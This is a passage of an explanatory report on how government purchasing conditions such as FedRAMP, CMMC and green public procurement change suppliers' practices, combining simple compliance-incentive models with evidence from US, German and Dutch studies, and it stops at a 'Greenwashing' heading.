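# How government purchasing conditions change supplier practice: evidence from cloud authorization, defense cybersecurity and green procurement, and what it shows for AI safety

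## What FedRAMP, CMMC and green procurement require of suppliers

Public procurement, the buying of goods, services and construction by governments, makes up about 12% of the world economy, according to a 2020 World Bank figure cited in the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Green Public Procurement*. Governments often attach purchasing conditions, which are requirements that a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract, to get suppliers to do things like pollute less or guard data better. A condition can concern the product, such as how much electricity a computer draws, or the supplier's conduct, such as how the firm protects the files an agency sends it.

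Governments have begun to set conditions on the AI systems they buy, partly in the hope of making those systems safer. It is not yet clear whether suppliers will change how they work in response, and much of the useful evidence comes from three older efforts. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) dates from 2011 and governs how US agencies approve the security of cloud services, which are software and computing power that customers rent over the internet. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors meet cybersecurity rules. Green public procurement is the practice, followed in many countries, of requiring or rewarding a lower environmental impact in what the government buys.

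### A condition of sale

A data security law binds all firms within its scope, whether or not they sell to the government, and a firm that breaks it risks a fine or a lawsuit. A purchasing condition applies only to firms that want to sell to the government, and they can avoid it by giving up those sales. McLaughlin (2020), in *Reforming FedRAMP*, wrote that the expense of authorization led some software vendors to avoid the federal market.

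In the FedRAMP statute, as reproduced by FedRAMP, Congress directs the White House budget office to set requirements for agencies to obtain an authorization when they operate a cloud service as a federal information system. The duty falls on the agency, so a cloud company without an authorization breaks no law, but it has fewer federal customers, or none.

A supplier is free to refuse a purchasing condition until it signs the contract. After that, the condition is a contractual promise, and a supplier that lies about keeping it can be held liable under general fraud laws.

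### FedRAMP

A FedRAMP authorization is the US government's security approval of a cloud service. Other agencies can reuse the approval instead of repeating the same review. In 2026 the program renamed it "FedRAMP Certification" because too many people had taken "authorization" to mean that the whole government accepted the risk, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

In the traditional route, which FedRAMP now calls Rev5, the agency first rates the system it wants to run by how much harm would follow if outsiders read the information, altered it or made it unavailable. It rates each of these three harms low, moderate or high, and the highest rating sets the impact level of the whole system, according to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*. The impact level determines the list of security controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, limits on failed logins, or procedures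 for opening and closing user accounts. The lists come from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and higher impact levels have longer lists.

The provider puts the controls in place, reconfiguring its service where necessary, and documents them. A third-party assessor, a private firm accredited for the program and usually paid by the supplier, then tests the result. According to McLaughlin, the assessor scans for vulnerabilities, runs penetration tests (staged attacks on the service) and examines the controls. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, the program may accept attestations only from assessors it has recognized, and an assessor that loses recognition twice cannot get it back.

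The agency reads the assessor's report and has the provider fix any gaps. If the agency is satisfied, a senior official signs an authorization to operate, a letter in which the official formally takes responsibility for the risk of running the system. FedRAMP checks the package and lists the service in its public Marketplace.

Other agencies can now reuse the existing assessment. A 2024 memorandum from the budget office requires them to presume that it is adequate for systems at the same impact level or below, unless they have a demonstrable need for more security or find the package substantially deficient. FedRAMP's 2026 rules also forbid an agency to demand extra evidence from an authorized provider unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Each agency must still sign its own authorization to operate, so one successful review makes it easier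 for a supplier to sell to many agencies but does not guarantee that any of them will buy.

The provider's duties continue for as long as it holds the authorization. FedRAMP long called this phase continuous monitoring, a term that most participants came to equate with vulnerability scans. The current rules go further by requiring quarterly reports, formal notice of significant changes to the service and, for some security incidents, notice within as little as 15 minutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

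A supplier does not always need FedRAMP authorization before it wins a contract. Under the budget office's memorandum, agencies may make authorization a condition of award only where enough vendors remain for effective competition, or where an exception to the competition rules applies. Some buyers do not ask for it at that stage. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) told staff that tender documents must not imply that a bidder needs an existing authorization to compete or win. The winner must still pass the department's own security authorization before its service goes into operation.

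A provider that fails loses its listing and the presumption that other agencies rely on. FedRAMP has few other ways to enforce its requirements. It signs no contracts with providers and describes its enforcement authority as minimal beyond requests for corrective action. It does use its power to revoke authorization. In July 2026 it emailed every authorized provider to test whether anyone was reading the security inbox. Ten services did not answer. FedRAMP's 2026 notice of the results publicly named them and gave their providers until August 4 to submit a plan or lose authorization the next day.

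### What FedRAMP 20x changes

Under FedRAMP Rev5, a provider explains in prose how it meets each control. FedRAMP 20x, launched in 2025, replaces much of that description with measurement. Providers report on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a security capability, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes, and must show that software keeps checking them. FedRAMP's 2026 certification rules require at least two automated checks for each indicator from providers seeking Class C, the class nearest to the old "moderate" level. Class C and Class B, which is nearest to "low", still require an independent assessment no more than three months old at the time of application.

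Under 20x, a provider no longer needs an agency sponsor and can apply to FedRAMP directly. It also has less reason to build a separate product, because 20x suits commercial services that already run on authorized infrastructure, whereas Rev5 typically led companies to build a government-only version of their service, a "gov cloud". This matters for the evidence because a safeguard that exists only in the government version doesn't protect a provider's other customers.

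FedRAMP also has a new entry level, Class A, for firms that have recently passed an accepted review such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial security audit. Agencies should not rely on a Class A authorization for more than twelve months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. A provider's class reflects how much information it shares and how much reporting it commits to. FedRAMP says that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is." A count of authorized services therefore shows how many providers have disclosed information and passed review, but assessing their security requires separate evidence.

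Applications for Classes B and C under the new route opened on August 31, 2026, according to the timetable in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to reach Class C under the full rules. New Rev5 applications end on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 authorizations last until at least the end of 2028. Most of FedRAMP's effects on suppliers so far have come through the older route.

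### CMMC

The Pentagon's program sorts contractors into levels by the information they hold. Federal contract information is material, not intended for public release, that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and law or policy restricts how people may handle it. Each kind of information has its own level, and a third level covers the programs most attractive to skilled attackers.

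| Level | What the supplier holds or does | Requirements | Who checks, in the program's full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards from the federal purchasing rules | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, revision 2 | The supplier or a third-party assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Work on high-priority programs that face sophisticated threats | Further controls drawn from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors |

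NIST SP 800-171 is the US standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on contractors' own systems. It covers areas such as staff training, two-factor authentication and risk monitoring. Contractors that handle CUI have had to follow it since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. For eight years the government mostly accepted contractors' word that they complied. CMMC keeps the same duties but requires proof of compliance, so a contractor that was already complying would have little to change except its paperwork.

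Self-assessment and outside certification use the same 110 requirements but differ in the proof they require. In a self-assessment, the supplier checks itself against the requirements, enters the result in a Pentagon database and must affirm every year that it still complies. In an outside certification, a third-party assessor reads the policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected safeguards, which makes it harder for a supplier to claim a requirement it doesn't meet. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the move to outside certification, which was due to begin that November, and left self-assessment in force.

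CMMC takes effect earlier in the buying process than FedRAMP usually does. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025), a contracting officer writes the required level into the contract clause, and a bidder must hold that level to receive the award. The rule exempts purchases solely of off-the-shelf commercial products. It also provides for flow-down, the passing of a purchasing condition from a main contractor to its subcontractors, so firms that have no direct dealings with the Pentagon must submit their own assessment results and affirmations. CSIS reports that main contractors often demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose current work involves no CUI, because they cannot be sure that future work won't.

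A supplier without the required CMMC level loses the contract. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, allows no open gaps at Level 1. At Level 2, it lets a contractor proceed on conditional status with certain gaps if the contractor closes them within 180 days. Falsely claiming compliance is riskier than admitting a failure, because prosecutors can treat the claim as a breach of the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension may heighten this risk, since the government now relies on the contractor's own statement.

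### Green public procurement

No single office runs green procurement, and its conditions vary from one tender to the next. The conditions take four main forms, which put quite different pressure on a supplier.

A minimum technical requirement excludes any bid that falls short. A city buying office paper might accept only paper made entirely from recycled fiber, which would exclude a mill that cannot supply it, whatever its price. Awarding points for environmental performance is less strict. If a transit agency awards 60 points out of 100 for price, 25 for reliability and 15 for low emissions, a bus with higher emissions can still win if it is cheap or reliable enough.

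Some buyers reward environmental performance by discounting a bid's price when they rank the bids. The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder, which certifies how well companies manage their carbon emissions, is used this way. Suppose a buyer grants a 5% discount for a certain level of certification. A certified builder's bid of €10 million then counts as €9.5 million and beats an uncertified rival's bid of €9.8 million, but the buyer still pays the winner the full €10 million. A supplier can work out what the certificate is worth to it before deciding whether to earn one.

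A contract clause governs what happens after the award. For example, a ministry might require its cleaning contractor to use only approved products and to report quarterly how much of each it has used.

How the buyer checks compliance depends on the form of the requirement. For a product, the buyer usually looks at an eco-label or a laboratory report when it evaluates the bids. For the ladder, it relies on an outside certifier. For a contract clause, the buyer's own staff must read the reports and occasionally visit the site. A supplier that fails a minimum requirement loses the sale, while one that falls short under scoring or a discount loses only an advantage. If someone notices that a supplier has breached a clause, the buyer may withhold payment or terminate the contract.

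Green procurement is also the least compulsory of the three for buyers. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment identifies voluntary targets, inconsistent carbon accounting and weak governance as common obstacles to effective green procurement. When a target is voluntary, a purchasing office can leave out green conditions, so suppliers have less reason to prepare for them.

### Four outcomes

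Suppose a purchasing condition requires two-factor login, and a year later every supplier on the government's list meets it. One of those firms used to let staff log in with only a password and now requires a second factor every day, so its practice has changed. If the firm also extends the new login to its commercial business, the condition may produce a spillover, meaning a change in practice outside the government contracts it covers.

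Another firm on the list wrote a login policy and showed it to the assessor, but left most accounts as they were. This is paper compliance, which means meeting a requirement in documents without making the change in practice that it was meant to bring. Some firms had already required two-factor login for years, so the condition only gave them a form to fill in. They will still look better than the firms that lost the contract. A difference between winners and losers that existed before the contract is a selection effect, and anyone who compares the two groups carelessly will attribute it to the condition.

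The list does not record suppliers that stop bidding because they judge the requirement too expensive. If those suppliers have the weakest security, average security among the rest rises even though none of them has changed anything.

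## Theory: when a buyer's condition should change what a supplier does

A supplier that falls short of a new purchasing condition can change its practice, declare that it complies without changing, or give up the sales. Economists usually assume that it chooses the most profitable option. This assumption is too simple for many firms, whose managers may care about honesty or misread the requirement, but it gives definite predictions about which suppliers will change their practice.

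### When adapting pays

A supplier gains from adapting if the profit it would otherwise lose at least covers the cost:

w × m × R ≥ F/T + c

On the left, R is the yearly sales the supplier would make under the condition if it won, m is its profit margin, and w is how much its chance of winning would fall if it didn't comply. On the right, F is the one-off cost of adapting, T is the number of years over which the supplier spreads that cost, and c is the yearly running cost.

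Suppose a government requires its suppliers to secure the files it sends them. Each supplier below earns a 10% margin and has a 50% chance of winning a contract if it complies and no chance if it doesn't. Each spreads the one-off cost of complying over three years. All the figures are invented.

| Supplier | Yearly sales (R) | Yearly gain (w × m × R) | One-off cost (F) | Running cost (c) | Yearly cost (F/T + c) | Result |
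|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large engineering company | $20 million | $1 million | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Adapts |
| Small machine shop | $1 million | $50,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | Leaves |
| Software firm that already complies | $5 million | $250,000 | $0 | $10,000, for paperwork | $10,000 | Stays as it was |

The machine shop would pay less than a quarter of what the engineering company pays, but it has only a twentieth of the sales and would need $1.4 million in sales to break even. The software firm satisfies the rule easily, but only its paperwork changes.

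The result depends heavily on w, which depends on how the buyer writes the condition. Suppose the buyer awards points for security instead of excluding insecure bidders, and the points raise a firm's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Then w is only 10%, the engineering company's gain falls to $200,000, and adapting would cost it more than it gains. The machine shop doesn't adapt either, but it can still bid.

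A firm that was unlikely to win anyway also has a low w. This fits the auction model in *Optimal discounts in green public procurement* (Chiappinelli and Seres, 2024), in which a preference for green bids gives the more competitive firms a reason to invest. Suppliers may also lower their estimate of w if they expect the buyer to waive the condition when too few bidders meet it.

T depends partly on how long suppliers expect the condition to last. If the machine shop could count on ten years of contracts, its yearly cost would fall to $42,000 and it would adapt. If it expected the government to drop the requirement after a year, it would have to recover the whole $120,000 in that year. Suppliers have reason to plan on a short T when a government announces outside certification and then suspends it, as the Pentagon has done with CMMC.

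### When a false declaration pays

So far this section has assumed that the buyer knows who complies. Under self-assessment, the buyer has only the supplier's word, and the supplier can compare the cost of complying with the risk of being punished for lying. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, measured that risk by the expected punishment, roughly the chance of punishment times its size. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100.

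A false declaration is therefore cheaper than compliance when

q × P < F/T + c

where q is the yearly chance of detection and P is everything the supplier would then lose, including fines and future contracts. The supplier must also expect to earn more from the sales than q × P, or it would do better to leave.

Suppose q is 5% and P is half a year's sales. The engineering company faces an expected penalty of $500,000, more than the $300,000 it costs to comply, so it complies. The machine shop faces an expected penalty of $25,000 and a compliance cost of $70,000. Since the contracts are worth $50,000 a year to it, it can expect to gain $25,000 by declaring falsely. This is paper compliance. Self-assessment lets the machine shop stay on the list and appear to have adapted, when strict checking would have made it leave the market.

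Now suppose a third-party assessor raises the chance of detection to 20%. Lying would cost the machine shop an expected $100,000, so it stops selling to the government. The check has removed a false declaration, but it has made files safer only in the sense that the government no longer sends them to that shop.

The check has more effect on a somewhat bigger shop, with sales of $2 million, a yearly gain of $100,000 and a compliance cost of $80,000. It would lie under self-assessment, where the expected penalty is $50,000, but comply under outside assessment, where the expected penalty is $200,000. If it must also pay the assessor $30,000 a year, however, its costs rise to $110,000 and it leaves too. Outside checking therefore produces real change only among suppliers whose gain covers the cost of both the safeguards and the check.

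Raising penalties without improving detection deters suppliers only up to a point. Stigler argued that catching every offender would cost any society too much, but also that heavy punishments have limits. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the punishment no longer deters an assailant from going on to murder. Likewise, a supplier that would lose everything for one false answer among the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 risks no more by falsifying the rest. A small firm also cannot pay more than it owns, which caps the penalty it faces.

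Repeating a false declaration somewhat raises a supplier's risk of being caught. In Stigler's formula, if the chance of detection is p for each offense, the chance of at least one conviction in n offenses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A supplier that falsely affirms its compliance three years in a row, with a 5% chance of detection each year, has about a 14% chance of being detected.

This arithmetic does not apply to a supplier that mistakenly believes it complies. The owner of a machine shop may think that a password on a laptop counts as encryption. A competent assessor would correct that belief, but a bigger fine would not.

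### Stopping at the pass mark

Even a supplier that adapts honestly has no reason under the rule to do more than the buyer asks. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, for a regulator that sets a minimum standard for AI models. In their model, higher compliance always costs more, and every developer that passes gets the same reward, which is permission to deploy. Each developer therefore spends exactly enough to reach the minimum, or submits nothing if deployment is worth less than that. Staying out is even easier under a purchasing condition, because the supplier can still sell to other buyers.

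The harm is greater if some suppliers would have exceeded the standard had it not existed. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, pointed out that a sharp line between green and ordinary products could lead such suppliers to do only what the standard requires, reducing the supply of the greenest goods even as more buyers choose green. They thought this most likely where an industry had written the standard itself to avoid stricter regulation.

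The American refrigerator market suggests how closely firms can design products to a threshold. Energy Star, a voluntary government label for efficient products, required refrigerators to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum until 2004, when the government raised the requirement to 15%, and then to 20% in 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2022) found that most models sat either at the legal minimum for efficiency or at the label's requirement, that manufacturers moved their models each time the requirement moved, and that few models exceeded it. This evidence comes from shoppers rather than procurement officers, but any buyer who checks only for a label gives manufacturers the same incentive to meet the requirement and go no further. *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde 2018) traced the problem to labels that give simple but incomplete information about quality.

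A buyer can counter this by rewarding suppliers that outperform their rivals. Bornstein and colleagues add a second stage in which the regulator randomly pairs the models that passed and gives a premium, such as a tax credit, to the more compliant of each pair. Every developer then spends more than the minimum. If developers value the premium at amounts spread evenly from zero to $1 million, a developer that values it at $600,000 would, under their formula, spend $180,000 beyond the cost of passing. The chance of winning the premium also drew in up to 15% more developers in their simulations.

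These results assume that the regulator can measure compliance accurately on a single scale. If it relies on self-assessment, a prize for the best score also rewards suppliers for exaggerating their compliance.

### How strict a condition should be

A pass mark can also be set at the wrong level. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2015), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, judged green criteria by how many polluting firms choose to adapt and invest in cleaner technology. They concluded that such criteria have limited potential and can even be counterproductive. To have an effect, a criterion must demand more than polluting firms' present technology can deliver. Otherwise the government buys from firms that already meet it, and no firm invests in cleaner technology.

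But each increase in strictness also raises F and c, so suppliers drop out. Lundberg and Marklund warn in *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control* that if adapting is costly, too few suppliers may do it for the environment to benefit much. Suppose ten cleaning companies each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If a city requires a 10% cut, all ten adapt and emissions fall by 100 tonnes. If it requires 40%, six adapt and emissions fall by 240 tonnes. If it requires 80%, only one adapts and emissions fall by 80 tonnes, because the other nine keep cleaning private offices and emit as much as before.

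A city that knew each company's costs could ask more of those that can adapt cheaply. Lundberg and Marklund note that the law may prevent this, because European procurement directives call for equal treatment of suppliers and for requirements proportionate to the purchase. The buyer usually has to set one level for every supplier, knowing little about how high it can go before suppliers stop trying to meet it.

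### When public purchases displace private ones

A condition can change what the government buys without much changing what suppliers produce. Suppose a paper mill makes 100 tonnes of recycled paper a year and sells all of it to private offices. The city then starts requiring recycled paper and orders 30 tonnes. If the mill cannot expand cheaply, the price rises and some of the offices switch to ordinary paper. The city's purchases are then greener, but the mill still makes 100 tonnes a year.

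This is the crowding out that Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, described for goods with rising marginal cost, where each additional unit costs more to make than the last. When the city stops buying ordinary paper, the price of that paper may fall, and private offices may buy so much more of it that total production grows. Marron found that total production can rise or fall, and that green procurement therefore increases environmental harm in some circumstances.

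Large economies of scale reverse the argument. If the mill needs one big order to justify a new machine, and the machine makes recycled paper more cheaply for everyone, private buyers may then buy more of it too.

Cybersecurity has features of both cases. A cloud company that has built two-factor login into its software can offer it to another customer at almost no cost. But skilled security staff are scarce, and assigning them to a separate government version of a service may leave fewer for the commercial version. FedRAMP's older route tended to produce such separate versions, so it seems more prone to crowding out than a condition that applies to one product sold to everybody.

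### Breaking a deadlock

The most hopeful argument for purchasing conditions applies to markets where each side is waiting for the other to invest. Simcoe and Toffel developed it for LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, and tested it on Californian cities. Developers may not commission green buildings because few local architects know how to design them, and architects may not learn how because few developers ask. Both might be better off if they invested together, but neither wants to go first and risk wasting the investment.

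Suppose it costs an architect $10,000 a year to maintain this expertise, and each green project earns the architect $4,000. Three projects a year would justify the cost, but a city with no such architect has no green projects. The city then requires its own new buildings to be green and commissions three a year. An architect trains for the work, and private developers discover that they can hire one and begin four green projects a year of their own. The city could now drop its policy, and the private projects alone would cover the cost of the expertise.

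The private profit from adapting belongs on the left-hand side of the participation rule, along with the profit from the government. Even the machine shop would adapt if secure file handling earned it another $20,000 a year from private customers. If the private profit alone covered the cost, a firm would adapt without a government condition, unless it was stuck in a deadlock of this kind.

The argument holds only in certain markets. Simcoe and Toffel noted that government accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, that green buildings can save owners money on energy, and that LEED was still emerging when their data began. They advised caution about markets where government buys little, where adopters gain few direct benefits, or where standards and technologies are mature. Defense contractors already know that their standard is NIST SP 800-171, so uncertainty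 about which standard will prevail can hardly be holding them back.

### Predictions

If the participation rule is roughly right, practice should change most in firms that were well short of the requirement and stood to win a lot of government business. Firms that already complied should not change after winning a contract, even if they perform better than the firms that lost. Researchers therefore need to know how winners performed before their first contract. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) gives selection of already green firms and crowding out as the main reasons why green contracts might leave a firm's overall environmental performance unchanged. Researchers can test for crowding out by checking whether a winner's private sales fall as its public sales rise.

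Suppliers with small government sales and high one-off costs should be the most likely to stop bidding. Bidding records, such as those from Swedish cleaning contracts, can show these departures. If no supplier leaves or changes its practice after a new condition is introduced, the most likely explanation is that most bidders already met it.

Where suppliers assess themselves, inspectors should find less compliance than the suppliers declared, with the widest gap where safeguards are expensive and detection is rare. When outside checks begin, some firms should fix their systems and others should leave. Either response could raise average compliance among the remaining suppliers. Scores should also bunch just above the pass mark, although bunching alone cannot show whether firms honestly stopped there or adjusted their answers to reach it.

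The deadlock and crowding-out arguments lead to different predictions about what happens outside public contracts. In an early draft of *LEED Adopters*, Simcoe and Toffel proposed looking at neighboring cities that had no green building policy of their own. Private green building should increase there if a city's policy lowers costs or persuades people by example, but not if public projects merely replace private ones. If there was a deadlock, specialists should also enter the market after the government commits to buying, and private demand should survive if the government later withdraws.

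## Natural experiments: what firms changed after winning green contracts

Firms that win green contracts may pollute less than other firms only because cleaner firms were already more likely to win. A government could rule this out by awarding contracts at random, but it would then often buy from the wrong firm. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, in which an event outside their control splits firms into roughly a treated group and an untreated one. The event is usually a firm's first green contract.

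### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in affected firms with the change in unaffected ones. If a steelmaker's emissions fall by 10% after it wins a green contract, while those of similar steelmakers without one fall by 6%, the method attributes the extra four percentage points to the contract. Lasting differences between the firms don't affect the estimate, because the method compares each firm with its own past. Trends shared by all the firms, such as a general switch from coal to gas, don't affect it either.

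The comparison is harder because firms win their first contracts in different years, which economists call "staggered" timing. The table shows invented emission figures for three companies.

| Company | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first green contract in 2010 | 100 | 88 | 82 |
| B, first green contract in 2013 | 100 | 96 | 86 |
| C, no green contract | 100 | 96 | 92 |

By 2012 A has fallen by 12 points and C by 4, so the contract has lowered A's emissions by 8 points. By 2015 A has fallen by 18 and C by 8, so the effect on A is 10. B is measured from 2012, the last figure before its contract. B then falls by 10 while C falls by 4, an effect of 6. The three estimates average 8.

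A careless analyst might also compare B with A after 2012, on the grounds that A's status did not change in those years. But A was still responding to its own contract and fell by 6, so this comparison would put the effect on B at only 4. The econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna devised an estimator that avoids the mistake, and the main American and Dutch studies both use it. For firms that first won in year g, it calculates the effect in a later year t as

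effect(g, t) = (winners' average change from year g − 1 to year t) − (average change over the same years among firms without a green contract)

and then averages the results over all the groups and years.

The method is valid only if, without the contract, the winners would have changed at the same rate as the other firms. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two groups changed at similar rates before the first contract. This check would detect a firm that had already been reducing its pollution for years, but it would miss one whose new chief executive replaced the boilers and started bidding for green contracts in the same year.

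### The federal recycled-content program

Chiappinelli and colleagues applied this method to a US program for products that manufacturers can make from recovered waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 61 such products, including paper, construction materials and park furniture. Federal agencies must buy versions with as much recovered content as practicable, unless doing so would leave too little competition, take too long, be unreasonably expensive or fail to meet the agency's performance standards. Agencies made exceptions for only 0.4% of the contracts for listed products.

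For most products, the EPA publishes the range of recovered content available on the market. It advises agencies to use the range because manufacturers may treat a bare minimum as their maximum target. A firm near the bottom of the range can see how far it trails its rivals. Checking is less demanding, since the supplier itself certifies before the award that its product meets the minimum, and then certifies or estimates the percentage it delivered under the contract.

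The researchers matched federal contract records with emissions and accounting data on listed companies from 2007 to 2019. Of the 1,023 firms in their sample, 356 won at least one green contract. The main outcome is emission intensity, the tons of greenhouse gases a firm emits per dollar of its assets. This measure counts emissions from the firm's own plants and vehicles, and from generating the electricity, heat and steam it buys.

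After a first green contract, firms' emission intensity fell by about 5% relative to firms that never won one. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5% to 10%. The drop became detectable in the second year and grew after that. Most of it came from the firms' own plants and vehicles, which suggests that they changed their production. Winners and other firms had similar intensities before the first contract, so there is no sign that agencies picked firms that were already cleaner.

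The study did not detect a fall in these firms' total carbon dioxide emissions. It estimates a 21% drop, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of about a fifth.

The winners' business results did not seem to suffer as their intensity fell. Revenue per employee rose by about 10%, although the gain took four to five years to appear. Research and development (R&D) spending also rose as a share of revenue. The 2024 paper proposes that green contracts led firms to invest in R&D, which made them cleaner and more productive.

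The evidence for that explanation is weaker than that for the fall in intensity. The data do not separate environmental research from other R&D, spending on environmental protection did not detectably rise, and the link between R&D and lower emissions is only a correlation. A 2025 version by Chiappinelli and colleagues, with Vítězslav Titl as a fourth author, reports the same main results, but its abstract no longer mentions R&D as the mechanism or states that the effects persist in the long run.

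### How well the American result holds up

Emission intensity is emissions divided by assets, so a firm can lower it without emitting any less. A company that emits a million tons and owns $10 billion in assets could cut its intensity by 5% by acquiring another $530 million of assets that emit nothing, such as office buildings or cash. The contract winners were large and growing, so their intensity could have fallen partly in this way. They averaged $86 billion in assets, against $40 billion for the other firms, and their lead appears to have been widening even before the first contract, which is why the researchers do not claim that green contracts made firms bigger.

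If growth alone lowered intensity, however, the winners' intensity should also have fallen relative to other firms' before the contract, but it didn't. The researchers also divided emissions by value added, which they define as revenue minus operating expenses, and found a larger drop. The table shows this and their other checks, with the estimates converted to percentages.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated fall in emission intensity |
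|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5% |
| Compares winners only with federal contractors that had no green contracts | 6% |
| Adjusts for earlier sales under ordinary federal contracts | 8% |
| Compares winners with firms that won their first green contract later | 5% |
| Covers only firms based in the US | 5% |
| Leaves out sectors with little or no green contracting | 7% |
| Divides emissions by value added instead of assets | 20% |
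| Uses a different difference-in-differences estimator | 3% |

Two of these estimates, the one for US firms alone and the one using a different estimator, are not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. Neither is a version of the main estimate that doesn't adjust for differences between industries. The effect is in the same direction in every estimate, however. The comparison with later winners is especially useful because those firms also went on to sell green products to the government.

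The researchers repeated the analysis using each firm's first ordinary federal contract instead of its first green one, and found no significant change in intensity afterwards. This makes it less likely that the effect came from the steady income that any government contract brings.

The exact figures are less reliable than the direction. A firm's emissions equal its intensity times its assets, so a 5% fall in intensity and a 21% fall in total emissions would mean that the winners' assets shrank by about 17% relative to other firms'. Yet the paper's charts show the winners growing. The estimate for total emissions is uncertain enough that the mismatch could be noise, but it is hard to base a precise claim on either number.

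The green contracts were also small relative to the firms that won them. The average winner earned $12.9 million a year from them, about 0.04% of its total revenue of $30.9 billion. At a profit margin of 10%, the rate in the earlier invented examples, they would yield $1.3 million a year. Cutting the average winner's emissions by 5% means removing about 270,000 tons, so the profit would pay for less than $5 a ton. A profit-seeking firm would make cuts on that scale only if they were very cheap, saved it money on fuel, or helped it win other business. These averages conceal wide variation, because a few firms sold far more than the rest and many winners had no green contracts in a typical year. Still, the gap between the size of the contracts and the company-wide effect is the best reason to suspect that something else changed at the same time.

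Firms with above-median green revenue reduced their intensity by about 13%, compared with under 5% for the rest. This makes the contracts look more important and fits the participation rule, since a firm with more sales at stake has more reason to adapt. But green revenue includes contracts that firms won after they had started to improve, so some may have sold more because they had become cleaner.

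The finding may not hold for small or unlisted firms, because the sample contains only listed companies with emissions records, and half of the winners' yearly records show assets above $16 billion. The paper reports a somewhat stronger effect among "smaller" firms, meaning the lower half of that group, but the difference is not statistically significant. Some "first" contracts may also be only the first in the data, because the EPA issued its first product guidelines in the 1980s and the contract records begin in late 2007. A firm that had already adapted in the 1990s would then count as newly treated, which would make the estimated effect too small.

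The emissions measure also leaves out suppliers' plants. If a computer maker switches to recycled aluminum, most of the emissions savings occur at the smelter, and the computer maker's own figures barely change. The study may therefore miss part of what the program was meant to achieve.

### Innovation in Germany and the Netherlands

Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, linked contract awards in Germany to firms' answers in an innovation survey and also used difference-in-differences. According to the summary by Chiappinelli and colleagues, they found that winning green contracts led firms to introduce environmental innovations. The effect came from small and medium-sized firms, and the study detected none among large firms.

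That pattern makes sense if a contract of a given size matters more to a small firm. But the outcome is less reliable than measured emissions, because firms describe their own innovations in a survey, and a firm that has just won a green contract may be more willing to call a modest improvement environmental. The survey also does not measure how much pollution an innovation prevented.

*The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* (Ryu, Schotanus and Titl, 2026) used patents to test whether Dutch firms became more innovative after first winning a tender that applied the CO2 Performance Ladder, the carbon management certificate that can earn a bidder a discount. The foundation that runs the ladder has an interest in a favorable answer. It supplied the certification data, and the study appears on the scheme's website. Titl also coauthored the 2025 version of the American paper,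 so the two studies are not fully independent.

The sample has 1,017 firms with patent data, of which 181 had both held a ladder certificate and won a public tender. Only 599 of the more than 20,000 firms that won Dutch public contracts appeared in the patent database, because most builders and service companies do not patent anything.

Certified winners' scores for the technical quality of their patents rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most firms score between 68 and 72, and a firm's score usually moves by less than 0.1 in a year, so the rise is larger than it looks. But the number of patents, their overall quality and their commercial attractiveness did not change.

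Ryu and colleagues chose technical quality as their main outcome partly because it was the only indicator with a robust, statistically significant result. They also gave theoretical reasons, such as the long time environmental inventions take to become profitable. Even so, choosing an outcome after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. If the ladder had no effect and the researchers tested four unrelated outcomes, they would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant result.

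The study attributes the improvement to the ladder because winners without a certificate showed no significant change, but a significant result in only one group does not establish that the two groups differ. On a simpler average of the effects, certified winners gained 0.426 points and uncertified winners 0.424. The "certified" group also includes firms that obtained their certificate up to two years after winning, as tenders often allow. The grouping therefore depends partly on what firms did after the award, and those that followed through may have been better managed anyway.

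Contract size seems to matter in the Netherlands too. Technical quality rose by about one point among winners of large contracts (at least €15 million for construction) and hardly changed among winners of small ones. The study found no clear difference between small and large firms, so it does not support the German finding on firm size.

The American fall in emission intensity came from firms that spent relatively little on R&D, while the Dutch patents improved mainly in industries that spent a lot. This may be because a firm can cut its emissions by installing equipment that somebody else invented, but needs its own engineers to produce better patents.

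### Greenwashing

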